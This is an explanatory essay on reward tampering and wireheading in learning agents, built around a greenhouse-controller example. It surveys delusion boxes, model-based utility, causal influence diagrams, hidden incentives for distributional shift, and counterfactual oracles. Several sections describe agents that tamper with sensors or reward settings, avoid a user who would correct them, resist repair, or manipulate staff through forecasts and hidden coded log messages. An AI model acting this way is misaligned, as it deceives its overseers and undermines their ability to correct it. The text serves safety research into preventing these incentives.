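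They present these results as "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, and do the same for a further result about environments that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its code intact. The box already supplies the maximum reward, so the agent can lose that reward only if something changes the agent. An agent that has deluded itself may therefore still resist anyone who tries to repair it.

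### Scoring the modelled temperature

The three agents that use the box all compute utility from their observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing it from the agent's model of the world instead. The agent learns a model that explains its history of actions and observations, then evaluates plans by their effects on the states in that model. A greenhouse planner of this kind looks for schedules that keep the modelled air around the crop at 20 °C, whatever the thermometer shows. If the model has learned how the pipe affects the thermometer, a plan to heat the sensor scores badly because the model predicts cold air and a false reading.

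Such an agent also has a reason to keep its sensors accurate. In one of Hibbard's two examples, a variable in the environment holds its value for four steps and then takes a new value, true or false, at random. The agent earns 1 for each correct guess of the next value, and it can overwrite its only observation of the variable. If it leaves the observation alone, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites the observation, it must guess blindly and averages 0.5. In the other example, the agent must infer a variable it never sees from two that it does, and Hibbard proves that this agent also leaves its observations alone.

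Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a proof for a broad class of agents. He also notes that the benefit disappears in a deterministic environment once the agent has an accurate model, because further observations add nothing to its estimates. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), whose title refers to an agent's manipulation of its own reward signal, treats agents that are still learning their utility function as a separate case. Such agents might distort the evidence in favour of a utility function that is easier to satisfy, whereas an agent with a fixed utility function over modelled states gains nothing by deluding itself.

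The main difficulty is finding the right state in the model. A designer has to define the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so Hibbard uses a specification, such as a verbal description or an image, that the agent later matches to a structure in that model. The specification may match several structures or none. For example, a MuZero-style controller may never represent temperature.

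Even a correct match can become wrong when the model changes. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that stores its beliefs as a pair of numbers. In today's model, (0.9, 0.1) might mean that the greenhouse is probably warm, but after retraining the same pair might mean that it is probably cold. A reward function that still used the old meaning would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

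The observations also have to contain the information. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations does not push it to represent a fact that no possible observation would reveal. They give the example of a gridworld, a simulated world of square tiles, where an agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It can also clear the lens again, so a good model has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. The grower, however, has only one thermometer, and its tampered readings cannot distinguish a warm sensor from a warm crop. If the grower walked round with a second thermometer once a week and entered the results, training would push the model to represent the sensor and crop temperatures separately.

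*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on the proposal, accepts that the proposal needs an accurate model but argues that inaccurate models cause simpler and equally serious failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) applies a related idea to an agent that cares for someone. It measures care by the recipient's actual state, so a falsified report or a hidden observation does not count as success. This works in a small finite model, but the paper leaves open whether a large model forms an internal description of that state.

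### Judging the future by today's reward function

The controller could also earn more reward by leaving the thermometer alone and widening the target band stored in its software. A standard planner scores each future state using whatever reward function will be in force by then, so a plan that makes the function more generous looks attractive. Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, which scores all future states using the function in force now:

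$$\sum_{t} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here S_t is the state at time t, Θ_t is the reward function's settings at that time, and k is the present time. If the planner scores next week's temperatures against today's band, widening the band tomorrow does not raise the score.

This protects today's settings even if they are wrong. In another gridworld, the agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A user standing in the grid will correct the mistake if the agent passes by, and the agent can also switch either setting itself by stepping on a tile. Everitt and colleagues describe what three agents would do:

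- The standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.
- The second agent judges the future by its present reward function, and its plans allow for the fact that a changed function would change its later actions. It avoids the user and collects rocks.
- The third agent uses the same scoring but plans as if its present function would guide all its later actions. It neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

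The third agent behaves well because its plans leave out how its actions affect its own future aims. This works only if the reward depends on the state of the world and the settings affect the world solely through the agent's actions. The second condition would fail in a greenhouse where the staff read the target band off the screen and adjusted the boiler to match. Unlike the second agent, the third also does nothing to protect its settings from accidents. A designer has to decide whether accidents or mistaken settings are the bigger risk.

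### Which arrow creates the incentive

These remedies all break a causal route from the agent's actions to its score. A causal influence diagram makes such routes visible. Squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for utility, and an arrow from X to Y means that X may directly affect Y. A diagram of one night in the greenhouse has a square for the action, circles for the temperature, the thermometer reading and the model's parameters, and a diamond for utility. It needs these arrows:

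- Action → temperature → utility, because heating warms the crop and warmth helps it grow.
- Temperature → reading, and action → reading, because the thermometer responds to the air in the greenhouse and to the nearest pipe.
- Reading → parameters, because the nightly update trains the model on the reading.
- Parameters → utility, because the updated model will guide tomorrow's heating, which affects tomorrow's growth.

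Utility here depends on the temperature, as in Hibbard's proposal. If it depended on the thermometer reading, there would also be an arrow from the reading to utility.

Farquhar and colleagues restate a theorem that a diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to control X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision to utility through X. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives an intuitive version of the underlying definition. An agent has an incentive to control X if it would matter how it chose to influence X, assuming it could make that choice separately from all its other effects.

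An agent's actions affect its readings, the readings change its model's parameters, and the parameters affect its utility. Stop-gradients do not keep a planner from choosing actions that produce convenient training data, so even a separated agent may have an incentive to control what its own model learns.

Suppose a cold reading tonight would make tomorrow's controller more cautious. The current model estimates that tomorrow's normal schedule is worth €10 and the cautious one €7. The controller can spend €1 on gas to warm the thermometer, which keeps the cold reading out of the records.

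| | Warm the thermometer | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Planner includes parameters → utility | €9 | €7 |
| Planner omits parameters → utility | €9 | €10 |

The first planner predicts that an accurate reading will lead to a schedule it rates as worse, so it spends €1 warming the thermometer to prevent the update. The second assumes that the current model will still choose tomorrow's schedule whatever the thermometer shows, so it expects no benefit from spending the €1.

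Only the decision model changes. The predictive model still learns from every reading, but the planner uses a version in which tonight's readings don't affect tomorrow's choices. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents whose rewards depend on their beliefs. They find that agents that plan for changes to their predictive model may have an incentive to preserve it, while agents that ignore those changes have no incentive to influence it. This result requires that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

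The decision model is deliberately wrong because it leaves out this arrow. The second planner predicts €10 tomorrow, but the updated controller will choose the cautious schedule, which the present model values at €7. Without the arrow, the planner also ignores future learning, so it assigns no value to trying an unfamiliar schedule just to find out what it does. The designer has to arrange such trials separately.

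### Holding a variable at its default

If the decision model omits the effect of an action on some variable, it still needs a value for that variable. Path-specific objectives supply one. For each candidate action a, the planner predicts all the effects as usual, except that it gives the delicate variable Z the value it would have had after a default action ā:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

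In the greenhouse, Z could be tomorrow's model parameters and ā last night's schedule. The planner would predict the readings that last night's schedule would produce tonight and the parameters that the update would compute from them. It would then use those parameters to evaluate every schedule. No schedule could score better by changing the parameters, but its effects on the crop and the gas bill would still count.

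Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to find the default value. A designer can simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or hold the variable at its present value, as when an agent judges the future by today's reward function. The default value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the incentive returns.

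They demonstrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get through. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate and holds it at its present value, the planner evaluates this plan as though the person were still on the path. The plan then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

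Under this method, nothing in the agent's objective makes it careful around the person. In the same example, when 10% of its actions are random, the agent sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short path, because the person no longer blocks it, and its average reward rises from 1 to 1.43.

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if side effects like this are unlikely to harm it. They tested an unstable case by treating users' preferences as delicate in a simulated content recommender. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in those preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But users in the simulation became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. The greenhouse thermometer's reading is also unstable. A controller might run the pipe nearest the thermometer hot to save seedlings beside that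 pipe. This would distort the reading as much as deliberate tampering, and the planner would not score a schedule higher for avoiding it.

The method also requires knowing what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments generally cannot identify these path-specific effects. An agent can compute them in a simulation, but the result is only as good as the simulator's causal model. The designer must also decide which variables are delicate and draw a causal graph that contains them, which is difficult outside simple examples.

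### Tests of the remedies

Most of this work is theoretical, and *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) described empirical demonstrations of wireheading as limited. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) adds a clear demonstration. It studies agents with bounded rewards, which level off once a need is satisfied, much as the grower's controller gains nothing more once the reading is inside the target band. In a gridworld puzzle called DoorKey, these agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs. When they also had an action that tampered with the reward, they solved it in 2 of 80. In a second puzzle, successes fell from 20 out of 20 to zero, although the experimenters had expected six. Bounding the reward removes the incentive to push a reading ever higher, but a fake reading inside the band still gives the same reward as a real one.

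Remedies have had some success in simple simulations. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports that myopic training prevented multi-step cheating in a gridworld where an agent could block the camera that determined its reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) more directly tests judging the future by present values, by adding a filter to standard model-free learners. Whenever the learner receives a reward that its learned reward model didn't predict, the filter trains two temporary copies of the learner, one with the new experience and one without it, and scores both using the learner's present estimates of reward and value. The experience enters the training data only if including it does not lower the score.

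The experiments covered four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. The unprotected learners exploited the faulty rewards, while the filtered ones performed about as well as learners trained on the true reward. In the rocks-and-diamonds task, a switch raised the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10, and the filter rejected the experiences that would have taught the agent to collect them. A simpler version, which froze the reward model and dropped the filter, did as well in five of the seven tasks but failed where the frozen model contained errors.

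Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the filter's scores are always within ε of the true return, the filter rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. With scores accurate to €5, for instance, it would block any experience that would cost the grower more than €10, but it might let through one that would cost €9. Nothing ensures that ε is small, however. The learner also needs some initial data free of cheating, and without it the filter gave no protection. If the initial estimates favour the wrong behaviour, the filter can entrench it.

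The filter also controls what the agent learns but not what it does, so the agent can still tamper while it explores. The filter then discards that experience and resets the environment, which a grower couldn't do with a frozen greenhouse.

One of the gridworlds is a tomato garden where plants dry out at random and the agent has to water them. A bucket in the garden makes every plant look watered. The filter prevented cheating there only when Opryshko and colleagues gave it a transition model that tracked the plants' true condition. They tested a learned transition model in only one task, where the agent could cheat by using a tile that gave an unearned bonus, but its observations stayed accurate. A greenhouse controller that can heat its own thermometer would have to learn its transition model from that thermometer's readings.

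## What the i.i.d. assumption guarantees, and what happens when it fails

A controller affects its own training data even if it never heats its thermometer, because every schedule it runs changes that day's readings and often the next day's too. The i.i.d. assumption rules this out. The assumption has two separate uses, and an agent that acts on its predictions loses both.

### Two uses of one assumption

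First, the i.i.d. assumption removes the incentive to steer the data, even for a learner that adds up its loss over many years. If every night's data come from the same distribution whatever the controller did before, no forecast or action can make later nights easier to predict.

The second use is statistical. Suppose a grower tests a fixed model on m nights, with a loss between 0 and 1 each night. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, the average loss on those nights is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

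$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the expected loss on a new night. For 1,000 nights and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.043. If training picked the model from a million candidates because it scored well on those same nights, the margin has to cover all the candidates at once and grows to 0.094. This is the sense in which accuracy on past data limits the error on new data.

Either use of the assumption can fail without the other. Krueger and colleagues describe a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. The statistical margin no longer applies, but the predictor didn't cause the snow and can't gain by steering the weather. The boiler forecast of 0.4 is the reverse case. As long as the screen shows 0.4, the boiler runs on 40% of nights, and past nights are a good guide to the next one. But the forecaster still has an incentive to steer, because a forecast of zero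 would change what the staff do and would score better.

An acting agent loses the first guarantee because tonight's heating affects tomorrow's readings. It loses the second because each new plan can take the greenhouse into conditions that the old records barely cover. The resulting shift can be covariate shift or concept shift. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as more cool afternoons in the records after heavy venting in March. Concept shift is a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs. For example, if months of frost warnings have led the staff to heat earlier, the same evening weather is now followed by a warmer night inside the greenhouse.

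### Shah and Demski on why predictors don't steer

Demski argued in *Partial Agency* that gradient descent gives Monday's forecast no credit for making Tuesday easier to predict. In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that the i.i.d. assumption often explains this. He imagines an ideal algorithm outside the universe that runs all of history with an agent in it, computes the agent's reward at the end, improves the agent and restarts history. This algorithm would teach the agent to use every effect of its outputs.

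Real learning algorithms are part of the world and can't rerun it. They cut experience into data points and treat these as independent samples, so training ignores any influence that crosses a cut:

- In supervised learning, a data point is one question with its answer. Training gives no credit for the effect of the first answer on the second question.
- In reinforcement learning, it is one episode, and effects on later episodes go uncredited.
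- In a repeated game, it is one play of the game. Training treats the opponent's strategy as fixed, even if the opponent is adapting.

Demski at first agreed, but then called i.i.d. "a red herring". His counterexample is Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about its entire stream of data. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation. This procedure doesn't require independent data. Demski argues that it still won't systematically learn to steer, because the update doesn't depend on which hypothesis controlled the forecast at the time.

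Suppose a manipulative hypothesis holds 99% of the weight, so the screen shows roughly what it predicts. On Mondays it shades the forecast, giving 40% to what then happens when an honest forecast would give 50%. The shading keeps the staff to a fixed routine, so the hypothesis can give 90% to what happens on Tuesdays. A free-riding rival holds the other 1%. It gives the honest 50% on Mondays and the same 90% on Tuesdays. Tuesdays therefore don't change the odds between the two, while each Monday multiplies the manipulator's odds by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Those odds start at 99 to 1 and fall below even after 21 weeks. The rival then has most of the weight, so the shading fades from the screen and the routine lapses.

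Shah replied that he had meant i.i.d. as a particularly clean example, not as an explanation of every case, and Demski apologised for misreading him. They still disagreed about how useful this is. Shah's intuition was that any such limit a designer could train into a powerful system would either handicap it too much or not work.

The free-rider argument depends on rival hypotheses sharing the benefit of the steering. Demski later described a case where they don't. A Bayesian predictor weighs a fixed set of hypotheses, each of which can also write to diagnostic logs that people read. A message that made the world more predictable would help many hypotheses, so the one that wrote it would gain little weight. A hypothesis gains more if its message causes events that only it predicts.

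For example, one hypothesis might produce tips that persuade the greenhouse staff to leave the boiler off on nights picked by a secret code. On those nights, this manipulator uses the code to assign a 90% probability to the boiler being off, while the other hypotheses assign 10%. Each time the staff follow a tip, the manipulator's odds against the others increase ninefold, so four such nights raise its weight from one in a thousand to 87%. The predictor as a whole does badly, and on the first of these nights it assigns only about 10% to what happens. A free-rider would need the code, and even then it would have no advantage, because writing the tips doesn't make the manipulator less accurate.

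Demski was therefore right that a predictor may not steer even when the data aren't i.i.d., but competition between hypotheses removes only steering that has a downside for the manipulator and helps its rivals as much as it helps the manipulator. He thinks the harmful kind can also arise without logs, through the forecasts themselves, though less clearly. He is less sure about neural networks, because gradient descent adjusts a single hypothesis rather than weighing many against each other. If the data were i.i.d., neither kind of steering could work.

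### Tests of hidden incentives

Another commenter on the essay suggested that evolutionary algorithms might keep parameters that lower future losses but raise the present one. The commenter later withdrew the argument, and Demski doubted that the effect would last. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues are relevant because one of their training methods selects among whole learners. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a 2019 workshop version of their work, had already pointed out that online training with meta-learning, in which one learning process tunes another, could create such an incentive.

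Their first test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At every step the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and a hidden state s is either 0 or 1:

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal N(0,\, s\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal N(0,1), \qquad s_{t+1}=0 \ \text{ if and only if } \ \hat y_2 > 0.5$$

Both targets have a mean of zero, so the most accurate prediction is always zero for each. But a prediction above 0.5 for y₂ sets the next state to 0, and y₁ is then exactly zero and easy to predict. With σ² = 1, the expected squared errors once each strategy has settled are:

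| Prediction for (y₁, y₂) | Error on y₁ | Error on y₂ | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Steering: (0, just above 0.5) | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Steering costs 0.25 now and saves 1 at the next step. Plain gradient descent almost never learned to do it, as Demski's argument predicts.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning that trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often steered. Shorter intervals made this more likely because selection happened more often. The loss function and gradient updates were the same as before, so only the selection between learners can explain the change.

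In the second test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point now and takes away a full point on the next move. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The learners used a discount factor of zero, so training should optimize only the immediate reward and lead them to defect. The test checks whether training is myopic, so an agent passes by defecting. Plain policy-gradient learners passed, but many failed when population-based training was added.

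The failures occurred even with an interval of one step, when selection uses only a single reward, so comparing learners over longer periods can't be the whole explanation. A single reward still carries information about the past because an agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated before. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns ½, so selection copies it over one of the others. In the next round, the copy earns ½ and the original earns −½. By the third round, both are playing against their own earlier defections and earn −½, while the cooperators earn 0, so selection starts to copy cooperation back.

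They checked the two explanations with algorithms that each had only one of the properties. In one, the outer level of training used a policy gradient on the summed reward of the last T steps. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than one, which supports the explanation based on longer periods.

The other algorithm was Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, again with a discount of zero and no outer level. The agent explored at random only 10% of the time and otherwise chose the action with the higher estimate, so its previous move usually matched its present one. If the previous move had been equally likely to be either action, defecting would have looked better, with an average reward of 0 against −½ for cooperating. Defecting after a run of cooperation earns ½ and raises the estimate for defection. Once that estimate is higher, the agent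 defects repeatedly and earns −½ each time, which lowers the estimate again. In the failing runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07, and the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time.

This happened in three of the five runs the paper highlights and in 10 of 30 overall. It persisted in runs extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But it needed a contrived start, in which the agent had one artificial memory of defecting against a defection and its previous move at the first step was set to cooperate. Without a start like this, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that a zero discount doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary Q-learning would go wrong.

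### Swapping the learners around

The proposed remedy is context swapping, in which several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move to a different copy at every step. A learner that steers still takes the loss, but the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so steering gives the first learner no advantage in selection. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

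In both tests, swapping reduced steering almost to the level of plain training, and in the Q-learning runs it eliminated agents that mostly cooperated. The main exception was small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method needs separate copies that stay alike and don't influence one another. Krueger and colleagues found how much this matters in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article the current user would click, and its output determined which article appeared at the top. Users became more interested in the topic of that article. Their loyalty to the service also rose and fell with their interest in the top article, so the types of user it served well came back more often.

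The simulation causes some drift under any training method, so the experiment tested whether population-based training would increase it. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made the network accurate sooner, but the user base and the users' interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. Greater accuracy alone doesn't explain the extra drift, because population-based training caused more drift than plain training at the same accuracy when that accuracy was above 60%, though it caused less below that level. The pattern held only if the user types started out about equally common and the user base could change faster than users' interests.

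Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce this drift, and it slowed learning when there was no population-based training, probably because the copies had diverged. After a network learns to serve one set of users, swapping moves it to a copy with different users, where its predictions no longer fit.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, has published code for replicating parts of the prisoner's dilemma test. A later, related paper, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024), describes language models whose outputs change the world, which then changes the models' later outputs. It found that these loops can lead a model to optimise an objective while causing harmful side effects. The effect occurs at test time, after training is over, so this isn't a replication, but it suggests that freezing a model's parameters won't prevent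 every loop through its inputs.

### Episodes, resets and ergodicity

If the data an agent collects aren't i.i.d., a designer can try to arrange its experience so that they nearly are. This is easy in a simulator, where the designer can end each episode after a fixed time and reset everything to a random starting state. As long as the policy stays the same, the episodes are independent draws from one distribution, so Hoeffding's margin applies to whole episodes. An action also can't affect later episodes if the reset leaves nothing behind.

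The reset doesn't prevent steering within an episode. Shorter episodes leave less room for it, but they also exclude consequences that the designer wants the agent to consider. Ending episodes nightly would remove any benefit from making tomorrow's readings easier to predict, but also the benefit of growing fruit that ripens in 50 days. A real grower can't reset a greenhouse, because the soil keeps its moisture, the staff remember last week's forecasts, and dead plants can't be revived.

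Demski argues in *Partial Agency* that learning is always episodic to some extent, because a learner has to do roughly the same thing repeatedly and get feedback. Reinforcement learning theory often assumes ergodicity, which he describes as an agent eventually returning to the same state and being able to try again, however badly it has failed. He calls this a "soft" episode boundary. Discounting has a similar effect. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a reward a year away counts for less than 3% of the same reward today.

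Ergodicity can make up for the lack of i.i.d. data, but the agent then needs more data. In an ergodic environment, averages over one long history approach the averages over the distribution of situations that a fixed policy visits. But consecutive days resemble each other, so each day adds less information than an independent one would. If the model's loss on one day has a correlation of 0.9 with its loss the day before, and the correlation fades geometrically, the average over 1,000 days is only about as reliable as an average over 53 independent days. The guarantee also assumes a fixed policy, while an agent's policy changes as it learns.

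An agent in an ergodic environment can still affect later days, so it still has an incentive to steer them. Ergodicity also fails in the situations where mistakes matter most. If a controller lets the pipes freeze and burst, waiting won't restore the greenhouse, so the controller can't learn from experience that some actions are irreversible without taking one of them.

### Learning from the agent's own policy

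The statistical guarantee can also hold when the policy changes, if the model keeps learning from the states its policies visit. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) compares this approach with learning from a fixed batch of data. "Agnostic" means that the true system need not be among the models the learner can represent, which is normally the case for a greenhouse.

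The batch method draws situations and actions independently from an exploration distribution ν, such as an expert's behaviour with some random variation, then fits a model to the observed results and plans with it. The training data are i.i.d., but the planner may still fail because its policy goes where the data are sparse. For a policy π, let c_π be the largest ratio, over all pairs of situation and action, of how often π visits the pair to how often ν does. If a certain kind of dawn venting makes up one in a thousand of ν's samples and half of the new policy's, c_π is at least 500.

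Write C(π) for the total discounted cost of π, and suppose that the planner finds the best policy for its model. Ross and Bagnell prove that the chosen policy π̂ compares with any other policy π′ as follows:

$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi') \le \frac{c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'}}{2}\, H\, \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the model's average error on the exploration data, and H contains the squared effective horizon, as in the simulation lemma. The factor c_π′ is unavoidable, since no learner can be sure of matching a policy that reaches situations the learner never explored. The factor c_π̂ comes from the search loop, and nobody can know its size before planning. The safest exploration is therefore often uniform over everything the system could do, which makes the bound grow with the number of situations and actions.

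Their alternative adapts an earlier method called DAgger. In each round, half the new data come from ν and half from running the current policy. The learner updates its model, plans again and repeats. To choose the models it uses a no-regret algorithm, as Farina and Perdomo did for forecasts. Such an algorithm needs no i.i.d. assumption about the rounds, so it doesn't matter that each policy changes the data for the next model. The bound becomes

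$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi') \le c_{\pi'}\, H\, (\varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{regret}})$$

where ε_model is the lowest average error that any available model could reach on all the data, and ε_regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The factor c_π̂ has gone. This is because half the training data now come from the policy itself, so a model can't have a low training error and a high error where the policy goes.

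The two bounds can differ greatly. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.9, so a policy's total cost is at most 10 and H is 90. With a model error of 0.001, c_π̂ = 500 and c_π′ = 2, the batch bound is 22.6, which is uninformative because it exceeds 10. The iterative bound is 0.18 once the regret is negligible. But the two errors are measured on different data, and an error of 0.001 may be harder to reach on the mixture.

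According to the theorem, either the method finds a good policy or no available model fits all the collected data well, in which case the designer needs a better class of models. A batch learner, by contrast, can fit its data well and still control the system badly.

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter, repeating each experiment 20 times. They tried three exploration distributions, based on the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the same expert with added noise. In both hovering tasks, the batch method did well with only one of the three. The iterative method did well with all of them given enough rounds, and eventually hovered better than the expert. An earlier iterative method, which used the expert only in the first round, stopped improving too soon. An even split between exploration data and the agent's own prevents this by keeping the exploration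 share large enough to affect the model.

The method is demanding for a grower, who needs exploration data from states near those a good policy would visit, a known cost function, and a way to reset the system before every trial run. Every round also tries the latest policy on the real system, and some of the early policies will be bad. A failure in a simulator does no harm, but a grower could lose a crop to freezing. The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence or a random mixture of them all. It covers the last policy only if the policies converge.

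The proof also assumes that the system follows fixed rules and that the learner observes its true state. The first assumption fails when staff react to a forecast that the model doesn't record, and the second fails when the controller can heat the thermometer. The method therefore addresses the search loop, but forecast loops and tampering loops need other safeguards.

### Scoring only the answers nobody read

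A forecast differs from an action in that it affects the greenhouse only if somebody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact to remove the incentive to steer. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. Most of the time, their counterfactual oracle gives its answer, receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an erasure event E hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. With F for the quantity in question, o for the answer and S for a proper scoring rule, the reward is

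$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. Since nobody sees o when it counts, o can't influence F, and the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it.

This solves the problem of the frost warnings, where the chance of frozen pipes was 0.9 − 1.5p after a forecast of p, and retraining made the forecast swing between 0.9 and zero. Suppose the staff treat a blank screen as a forecast of zero. The pipes then freeze on 90% of erased nights, so an oracle trained on those nights always forecasts 0.9. When the staff read this forecast, they heat the greenhouse and the pipes survive. Every published forecast looks wrong afterwards, but it correctly gives the chance that the pipes would have frozen without a warning.

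Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased before anyone read it, the company earned its base profit, which ranged from 0 to 25 across the companies. If the prediction was published, the company earned 70% of its base profit plus 60% of the prediction. A company with a base profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones, where, by this formula, the mean squared error would level off at about 19. A forecaster trained on published predictions with a stop-gradient would instead settle on 10.5 for that company, and the company would then earn 10.5.

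Collecting the training signal also puts the grower's pipes at risk, because nobody sees the warning on an erased night and the pipes will probably freeze. If one night in a hundred is erased, collecting 100 scored forecasts takes about 27 years. Erasing one night in ten shortens this to less than three years but leaves the pipes unprotected on ten times as many nights per year.

The design also requires that the automatic system can check the answer and is hard to manipulate. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must try the treatment after an erasure, even though nobody has seen the oracle's answer. People also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle when the first answer is erased. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer, so an oracle's answer would again influence the outcome.

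*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the argument as a diagram with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the second has an arrow to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. But the two copies are separate only within a single question. If months of published warnings have changed how the staff heat the greenhouse, those habits also affect the nights when an erasure occurs. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore limit their safety claim to tasks that remain episodic.

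Erasure doesn't work for the planner. Heating warms the greenhouse whether or not anyone is watching, so a designer can't score the planner on actions that had no effect. A separated agent could use erasure for the forecasts it shows on its screen, but its actions would still affect the data its predictive model learns from.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids real erasures by simulating them in the planning world, the model that the system uses to choose its answer. The system picks the answer that would score best if nobody read it, although in reality people read every answer. The staff therefore get a forecast every night, but the answers depend on the world model's prediction of how they would behave without one. The records contain no such nights against which to test that prediction.

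## What weakens the separation over time

Erasure, resets and stop-gradients are useful only if the designer wants to keep reward away from the predictive model. Designers often have a good reason to let reward influence it, because no model can predict everything, and predictions that don't affect any decision use up capacity without helping the planner.

### Accurate about the wrong things

Suppose the grower adds a camera to the greenhouse. Most of each picture is leaves and moving shadows, so a model that learns to predict pictures will use most of its capacity on them. The needle of the boiler's pressure gauge covers only a few pixels, so predicting it wrongly barely raises the loss.

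Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the underlying problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded next states, while the planner chooses actions to maximise reward, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. They compared the likelihood of 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole, and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, with the reward that a planner earned using each model. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on records of expert runs, but there was no clear trend on records that covered the whole range of states.

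They also took a cart-and-pole model with which the planner scored 176. They then searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. A designer who checked only the model's accuracy on those records would have preferred the damaged version.

*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compares models with similar total error and finds that when the noise is in irrelevant parts of the state, the planner behaves as it would with a perfect model.

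Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) built an extreme version of the camera problem in *Policy-shaped prediction*. They put a simulated running robot, the "cheetah", in front of a background of coloured squares that depended only on the time and the robot's last action. The background was intricate and entirely predictable, but useless. DreamerV3 learned to reproduce it accurately but lost track of the cheetah.

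Their method multiplies the error on each pixel by a weight that reflects how strongly the policy's choice of action depends on that pixel. Because these weights are noisy, it averages them over whole objects. A separate penalty discourages the image encoder from storing the robot's last action, which the model already receives as an input. The average scores over three runs were:

| Agent | Coloured squares | Ordinary background |
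|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 158 | 521 |
| DreamerV3 with the encoder penalty only | 324 | 674 |
| Full method | 383 | 712 |
| DrQv2, a model-free agent | 565 | 736 |

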